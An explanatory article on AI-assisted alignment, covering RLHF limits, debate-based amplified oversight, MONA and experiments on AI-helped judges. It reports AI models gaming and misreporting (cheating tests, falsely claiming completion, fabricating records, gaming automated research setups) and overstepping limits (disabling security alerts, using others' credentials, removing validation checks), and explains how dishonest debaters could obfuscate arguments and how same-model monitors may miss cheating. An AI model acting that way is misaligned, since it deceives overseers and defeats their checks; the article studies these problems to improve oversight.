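# AI-assisted alignment in the safety plans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organizations

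## What does it mean to use AI to align AI?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. AI-assisted alignment is any use of AI systems in that work, from showing a human rater a single mistake to running a whole research programme. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable models, all pursue it in some form, mainly because people struggle to check work they could not have done themselves.

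Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, use "misalignment" only for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it knows they are wrong. If an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information about overdue maintenance, they would call this a mistake, and ordinary safety engineering can deal with much of that. The distinction is blurry in practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too. Even though Shah and colleagues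 use "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases a model picked up in training, it is hard to say whether this case is misalignment or a mistake.

No one can measure alignment directly. As OpenAI explains, developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, so they rely on proxies: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers do not yet know how well these proxies predict behaviour in other situations.

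### Where human feedback gives out

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model is often a poor assistant. Developers can improve it by having people write good answers for it to imitate, but this is slow and costly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people have the easier task of comparing the model's answers and marking which they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model by trial and error so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model tuned this way, to an untuned model 100 times larger. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours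 of human feedback.

RLHF worked because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but it assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI called that assumption a fundamental limitation of RLHF, and gave the example of finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. Shah and colleagues use the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need so long to verify that the text does what the client wanted that labeling even one contract would be too expensive. In another of their examples, a person rates a move by AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and the obstacle is understanding the move rather than finding the time to check it.

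Training favours whatever answers raters approve of. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, an answer containing it scores as well as a correct one, and training does not remove it. Collecting more ratings would average out random mistakes but would not fix this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies this argument to research done by AI. It predicts that the surviving errors will cluster among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so that approval stops being good evidence of correctness.

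Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on whether the AI's task is crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, though people may still judge it well. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The dangerous cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think alignment research is full of these tasks, such as deciding what an experiment on today's model implies about a more capable one.

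Even when criteria are clear, a model can game them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures, which show that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argues that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

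Research on the rating problem is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight at Google DeepMind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. For Shah and colleagues, the ideal is feedback on an output as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons the AI had for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect.

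### Three roles for AI

Helping people judge is the most modest role. In the contract case, a second AI trained to find flaws points to a few lines among thousands of pages, and the lawyer decides whether they contain a real flaw. OpenAI tried something similar in 2022 with a model that critiqued its own summaries. People who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws on average. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that OpenAI had asked human writers to make plausible but wrong.

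The critic can also be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that critics sometimes invent problems. One response is to have another AI criticise the criticism, which leads to debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. It is unclear how far developers have adopted these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, though companies do not publish everything they do.

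AI can also take on bounded research tasks, such as writing code, running an experiment or auditing a model, while people choose the question and decide what the result means. OpenAI gives auditor agents considerable computing power to look for ways another model might misbehave. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, observes the model's response and adapts its next attempt. Audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit finds a problem that existing tests miss, OpenAI validates the finding and turns it into a fixed test that it can run on other models.

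Even a routine task requires an agent to make many decisions. An agent auditing a model must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret and present what the model did. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small choices affect whether the experiment is valid. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

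The most ambitious role is that of an automated alignment researcher, an agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a trial with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the imperfect demonstrations of a weak one, a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

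(strong model's result after weak teaching − weak teacher's result) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model only matched its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Each agent had a vague starting hint, a place to run code and access to a shared forum. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

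The results were weaker in follow-up tests. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas it had not been developed on. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, though it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Some agents also gamed the set-up. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and instructed the strong model to pick it, bypassing the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It had also deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The trial is good evidence that agents can search quickly for methods once people have defined the problem, but much weaker evidence that those methods will work elsewhere.

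Full automation would go much further. In the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues outline, agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and increasingly write the overall assessment of whether the next model is safe. Human researchers then have roughly the role of a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

### Why a plan can do without the automated researcher

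A developer can rely on AI to help people judge outputs without depending on it to run its research, as Google DeepMind does. Shah and colleagues favour automating alignment research when feasible, but as a way to accelerate the work rather than as the primary aim. They contrast this with OpenAI, whose primary aim, according to its 2022 post, was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, then hand over almost all of the intellectual labour to it.

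AI help with judging is useful even without automated research, because it gives a developer better feedback for the model it is training now, and the AI does not have to choose a research question to provide it. A plan built around automated researchers, however, probably needs AI help with judging as well. OpenAI based its hopes on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, "especially when provided with evaluation assistance". Such a plan depends mainly on this belief, because if it is true, a modest number of people can review a great deal of machine research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it is true for the hard, fuzzy tasks on which a verdict of safety depends.

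The companies differ in emphasis, and the difference could shrink. Shah and colleagues think it is plausible that AI will speed up AI development, leaving little calendar time to notice new problems. They write that work on reducing risk would then also have to become much faster with AI assistance, and that their approach can be specialised towards building a system that does safety research.

### Five questions for every plan

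"AI will help with alignment" can thus mean several quite different things. To compare one organization's plan with another's, it helps to put the same questions to each:

- Which tasks will AI do?
- How much autonomy will it have?
- By what date?
- With what resources?
- Who checks the result?

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, divides alignment work by task. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over experiments largely as a by-product of automating AI research in general. Conceptual research, in which he includes the design of tests, is harder to automate because there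 is no clear signal of progress. A promise to automate "alignment research" is therefore much smaller if it covers only experiments.

How much freedom an agent can use well seems to depend on whether people have already defined success for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). The agents had fixed benchmarks to improve on, and starting them from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead looked at the creation of benchmarks, where someone first has to decide what is worth measuring. It reports that people still play a pivotal role, above all in forming ideas.

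In 2022, OpenAI gave no dates that outsiders could use to check its plan, and said it did not know when its models would be capable enough to contribute meaningfully to alignment research. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will exist by 2030, but they are very unsure. They therefore take an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of measures that a developer can quickly add to its current training process. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, though it gives outsiders no deadline to hold Google DeepMind to.

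Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model behind one agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At such prices, experiments become plentiful and review becomes the constraint. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the core bottleneck in alignment research, and *Comprehension Audits* identifies no literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research would generate. Human reviewers may therefore be a scarcer resource than computing power, and a plan that states only its computing budget leaves them out.

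The hardest question to answer well is who checks the result. Chen and colleagues used a separate program to score each trained model, kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and had an AI monitor read every method's code before it could run. They detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. But the code monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents. Bowkis and colleagues warn that systems with shared weights and training data tend to share errors, so the true rate of cheating could be higher. One remedy is to use outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Someone must also check the evidence as a whole, because sound studies that share an assumption can all mislead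 in the same direction.

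## How does amplified oversight work?

Google DeepMind wants people to keep the final say over an AI system's work even when they could not have checked that work alone. Shah and colleagues describe an ideal in which people know everything an AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always judge those outputs correctly, which would let them rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight is a scaled-down version that aims for the feedback people would give on a single output if they were fully informed and had unlimited time to reflect. It addresses bad behaviour that the training signal rewards by accident, but not cases where a model gets accurate feedback throughout training and then pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation.

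No real overseer will meet that target, but the methods try to get closer to it by having AI look for flaws in an output. People then have the easier job of judging what the AI finds.

### From rating to cross-examination

A human rater cannot reliably rate the several-thousand-page contract alone, and an AI critic helps by pointing the rater to a few suspect lines. But the rater may be unable to tell whether the critique is accurate. For example, the critic could describe an ordinary liability clause as a trap, in terms that only a specialist would recognize as misleading.

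In debate, two AI systems can respond to each other's arguments before a human judge. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, training rewards whichever system the judge sides with. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The AI reviewing the code claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the AI that wrote the code defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up the version number, and doesn't need to have read or understood the rest of the code.

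Debate rewards honesty only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, and Shah and colleagues treat whether this is true as an open question. One difficulty is that the judge sees only one of the many lines of argument the debaters could have pursued, so a dishonest debater, unlike an honest one, can change its story to suit that line. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that "delivery" in a contract means the day the goods leave the factory if the dispute is about late fees, but the day they arrive if the dispute is about insurance.

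Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to stop this. At any point, either debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask it a direct question, such as what "delivery" means. The opponent no longer knows which answer would help it. Its reply carries over into the main debate, where the rules penalise any contradiction.

Iterated amplification is closely related to debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes its simplest form, in which a person answers a question with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the assisted answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In the limit, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people consulting one another. This works if people can always break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, by contrast, the judge needs to follow only the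 branch that the debaters dispute.

### What a limited judge could check in theory

The original argument for debate drew on computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve or check them. That argument models the human judge as a computer with limited time, whose number of steps can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that such a computer can solve alone, and NP is the class for which it can check a "yes" answer when given a proof.

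Shah and colleagues compare the move from demonstrating good answers to rating them with the move from P to NP. A standard example of an NP problem is deciding whether any assignment of values to a set of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a long list. Finding such an assignment may be infeasible, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the list.

Debate extends the range of problems a judge can decide to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about whether the first player can force a win in a board game are in this class. A written proof could be impossibly long, because it would have to cover every reply the opponent might make. But a single game between two perfect players would settle the question, and a spectator who knows only the rules could see who won, as the judge of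 a debate can.

Cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. A debater under cross-examination cannot adapt its answers to the context, so it has to commit to one fixed version of the proof, and the judge can then check a small part of it.

These results assume that the judge always decides the last, small claim correctly. The original version also assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and so never misses the best move. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to the analogy. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and that its advantage over people will probably come from facts it has learned about the world. Their objection is a good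 reason not to take the class names literally, but it matters less for the basic idea that checking one disputed step takes far less work than checking everything.

### A contract with 4,096 claims

Suppose an AI has drafted a contract and claims that the contract does what the client asked. A second AI disputes this. The drafter splits its claim in half, for example into the claim that the payment terms are right and the claim that everything else is right. Both halves must be true for the whole to be true. The opponent chooses a half to dispute, the drafter splits that half in two, and they continue for 12 steps. The debate could end at any of 2^12 = 4,096 final claims, but the judge reads only the one it reaches, which is small enough to decide by reading a sentence or two.

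Suppose exactly one of the 4,096 claims is false. If the opponent can locate the false claim, it chooses the half containing that claim at every step. After 12 choices, the judge reads the false claim and the drafter loses. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this kind of saving in general by measuring the minimum number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. It concludes that effective oversight of complex tasks may need very few human judgements.

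If neither debater can locate the false claim, the opponent has to guess which half contains it at each of the 12 splits. Each guess is right half the time, so a random path reaches the flaw with probability (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096. Otherwise, the judge reads a true claim and rewards the drafter for a bad contract. Training on such verdicts would teach the drafter that flaws go unpunished as long as nobody can find them. Running this debate 4,096 times might be feasible, but every extra split doubles the number of runs, and 30 splits would require about a billion.

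This is an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with an example from Barnes, in which two debaters argue about whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, and a quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into smaller claims: that it has no factors in one range, none in the next, and so on. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to find out which. Factoring is so hard for numbers like this that a widely used encryption system relies on the difficulty. The dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing the factors either. Obfuscated arguments also arose, without anyone designing them, in the debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

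An earlier fix, called doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But someone has to produce every final claim, which removes much of debate's appeal for very large problems.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to find fault with those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob, and the debate runs as follows:

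1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small starting reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with her.
2. Alice states whether Bob's current probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule works out whether the larger claim would then be true.
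4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. She chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. When k rounds remain after the current one, her reward for the round is

(1/ρ)^k × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

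Direction is +1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false. The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile Alice's argument is. The factor in front makes later rounds count for more, so if Bob lies for several rounds and an honest Alice catches him only at the end, she still comes out ahead.

In the contract example, suppose both debaters know that one of the 4,096 claims is false but not which. Bob gives the whole contract no chance of being sound, so Alice does not get the starting reward. He then gives each half a 1/2 chance of being sound, each quarter a 3/4 chance, and so on. In the last round, he gives the final claim a 4,095/4,096 chance of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low and the judge finds the claim true, she gains 1/4,096. If she happens to have picked the false claim, she loses 4,095/4,096. Weighted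 by their probabilities, the gain and loss cancel exactly. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain intuitively in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the dishonest debater has to identify an unreasonable probability, and its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable, in a sense explained below, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, where d is the number of levels of splitting. This holds however much computing power Bob has. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her average reward. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more.

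Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that Alice answers almost all questions correctly if training settles at a point where she is doing as well as she can, given that Bob responds as well as he can to whatever she does.

Stability is the most important of these conditions. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs every part to be true, ρ equals the number of parts.

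The contract has two parts at each split, so ρ is 2, and the theorem guarantees an honest drafter a reward of only 1/2^13, or 1 in 8,192. Alice no longer profits from obfuscation, but the difference in reward between good and bad drafting is so small that training would need thousands of debates to detect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at roughly ρ^d, which for the contract is again 4,096.

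Four of the same researchers have since shown that this weakness extends beyond one protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules, under which Bob can object that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she then loses at once. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with the odds weighted by how much each one matters to the conclusion.

If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her when the majority are against her, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one of them at random. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single bad paper would overturn her conclusion and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument. Checking everything in two levels of 99 subclaims would take 9,801 checks. With ρ at 4, Bob instead has at least a 1 in 16 chance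 of exposing a false claim in each debate.

This protocol works on each individual question, while prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which should make training easier. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgements if it treats the human as a black box, only asking questions and recording the answers. Debate therefore looks most promising where many pieces of evidence support a conclusion and a few can be wrong, and much weaker where one flaw can be fatal, as in a contract or a program's security. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for fuzzier ones. It is unclear how to handle fuzzy claims that a single flaw could overturn.

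The prover-estimator theorem is useful only when claims split into a few parts, because its bound on Bob's computing grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per split. The theorem also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. The proof builds him by a procedure that requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. The theory is also young. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

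Lechner and colleagues think debate theory generally neglects training. Most of it assumes that debaters already know how the judge will rule, but in practice they would have to learn this from verdicts. The researchers construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases are artificial, but they show that a game may be a poor way to teach honesty even if honesty wins.

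### Biased judges and reasons without words

Every protocol above ends with a person judging a small claim. Shah and colleagues say that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. Raters may prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with their own opinions, and are more likely to fall back on such shortcuts when tired. Debate does not remove these biases, and can reward debaters for steering the argument towards them. Shah and colleagues suggest avoiding questions where bias is extreme, or building a model of human bias and correcting for it, though they call learning such a model ambitious.

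A few wrong verdicts from the judge can lead the learner to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that, on some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. In debate, the rate of mistakes may never fall to the rate of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from k wrong ones, it eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels. This worst-case result does not show how much harm a typical judge's errors would do. Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for people only.

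*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it. A judge could therefore decide the disputed claim correctly and still form a misleading picture of the issues around it.

The other limit that Shah and colleagues admit is that an AI may have reasons it cannot put into words. A model may act on a statistical pattern in a huge dataset, or on a concept that has no short description. Suppose it has absorbed thousands of court rulings and predicts that judges will read a certain clause narrowly, but cannot cite any ruling that settles the matter. The prediction may be right, yet the model could lose a debate to an opponent with a neat but wrong argument. Shah and colleagues write that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but they offer no method for doing so.

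### Training with a weak overseer

Some researchers try to get good behaviour without first improving the feedback. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem that Anthropic gave its automated researchers, developers accept that the overseer makes mistakes and change how the model learns, such as its architecture, training objective or optimiser. They hope the model will learn what the overseer meant without copying the errors. A model that already understands contract law well might learn from patchy ratings to avoid bad clauses, including those the raters missed. Or it might learn to predict which bad clauses raters miss. Shah and colleagues see the core difficulty as the lack of a good theory of how to set up training so that the model generalises in the intended way.

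Attempts to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity have had a similar problem. One method looks for an internal signal that is consistent across a statement and its negation, as truth would be. Shah and colleagues report that arbitrary signals can pass this test. In practice, the method picked out whatever was most prominent in the data.

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Google DeepMind researchers developed, instead limits what training can reward. When an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it at the end if the program passes. The agent can therefore learn to write easy tests, which make the reward easier to get.

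Under MONA, training never uses the later result to reward the earlier step. An overseer rates the tests when the agent writes them, according to how useful they look for the job ahead. Tests that are easy to cheat earn nothing extra, even if the overseer never notices that they are easy to cheat. "Myopic" refers to training, which looks only at the current step. "Non-myopic" refers to the overseer, who looks ahead. (Hubinger uses "myopic" for something stricter, a model that chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by its consequences.)

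MONA reduces performance somewhat, because the agent will not discover a brilliant plan that looks pointless at first. The agent still has a reason to follow a long plan if the overseer can see its benefits in advance. MONA also does not help with a flaw that the agent introduces and gets approved within a single step, such as one bad clause in a contract. Shah and colleagues add that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. MONA could be combined with debate, since the overseer might use a debate to rate each step.

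Shah and colleagues planned to put most of their work on amplified oversight into debate. They can use its theory to study some problems before superhuman AI exists, and they can now use language models to test debate in practice. They were also more hopeful about improving the feedback through debate than about understanding generalisation well enough to rely on it. Shah and Farquhar reported that by July 2026 most of the amplified oversight team's effort was going into experiments on various forms of debate, which the team had not yet published.

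The preference for debate is a reasonable bet because debate at least has stated conditions that researchers can test and try to relax. But it is still unknown whether those conditions hold for real tasks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an existing sketch of a debate-based safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given use, has many more gaps to fill.

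## Does AI assistance make human judges more accurate?

AI assistance has made judges more accurate in some experiments, but has made no difference or made them less accurate in others. The result depends largely on what the judge was missing without it. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often judges are right with and without help. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees only the model's own case for its output, so debate is worth the extra effort only if it makes judges more accurate than consultancy does.

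### When the judge cannot see the text

The early experiments tested reading comprehension. Debaters could see a long passage and argued over a question about it before a judge who did not have full access to the text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument between human debaters did not significantly improve judges' answers. Julian Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more.

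Judges did worse with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in Michael's human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent with the same passage can point out that evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win such debates. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had this training, but not when a consultant had been trained to persuade.

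These judges lacked information, which is easy to supply. If the question is whether a character knew about a theft before she left the house, a debater can answer it by quoting the line in which she finds the safe empty, which the judge can understand as well as the debater can. Quoting a line of a mathematical proof does not help a judge who cannot follow the proof, because the judge can already see every line but cannot tell whether it follows from the one before.

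Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and others tested debate in 2024 with weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than on tasks with hidden information, and judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges answering alone. In Khan's study, debate's advantage also shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that part of the earlier gain came from debaters finding evidence.

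Real oversight involves both problems. The long contract is close to a hidden text, because a critic who finds the bad clause gives the judge missing information. With AlphaGo's move, the judge can already see the move. The reading experiments are therefore encouraging for the contract but provide little evidence about the move.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate works if the judge can see everything. Its tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was fairer to consultancy than most earlier ones because the consultant defended its own answer and never had to argue for a different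 one.

The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. The last column shows how much that score changed when debate replaced consultancy.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
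| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In the first two pairs, the critic was better than the judge at solving problems by almost the same margin, yet only the first judge benefited. Judges benefited when the critic was better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones and they checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked far less after seeing the critic's response, and summarised its objection as if it were evidence.

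Where debate did help, it lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 points. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, according to the paper, but a developer could run the same check on its own critic and judge before relying on them.

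### People as judges

Many experiments use AI judges because they are cheap, but Google DeepMind's plan depends on people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a trial with 507 human participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject.

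Each participant in the debate condition chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned answer and the participant could question it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final answers were still wrong more than 40% of the time. But the debaters couldn't quote from a text hidden from participants, so this is better evidence for debate than the reading experiments.

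Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy more. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confident judgements were also more reliable. Those given a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer could train on these verdicts alone, but it would have to discard most of the judgements it had paid for.

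The title oversimplifies the results for weaker AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already answered most questions correctly, so for them the experiment tests the ability to resist bad arguments at least as much as the ability to use good ones.

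### Evidence without a verdict

AI assistance can be much simpler than a debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied checking whether sentences written by Google DeepMind's Gemini models are accurate, a task that matters to the company now. Its AI fact-checker breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time.

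People were still useful where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI, which Shah and colleagues call hybridisation, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

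They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other version of the assistant significantly improved accuracy.

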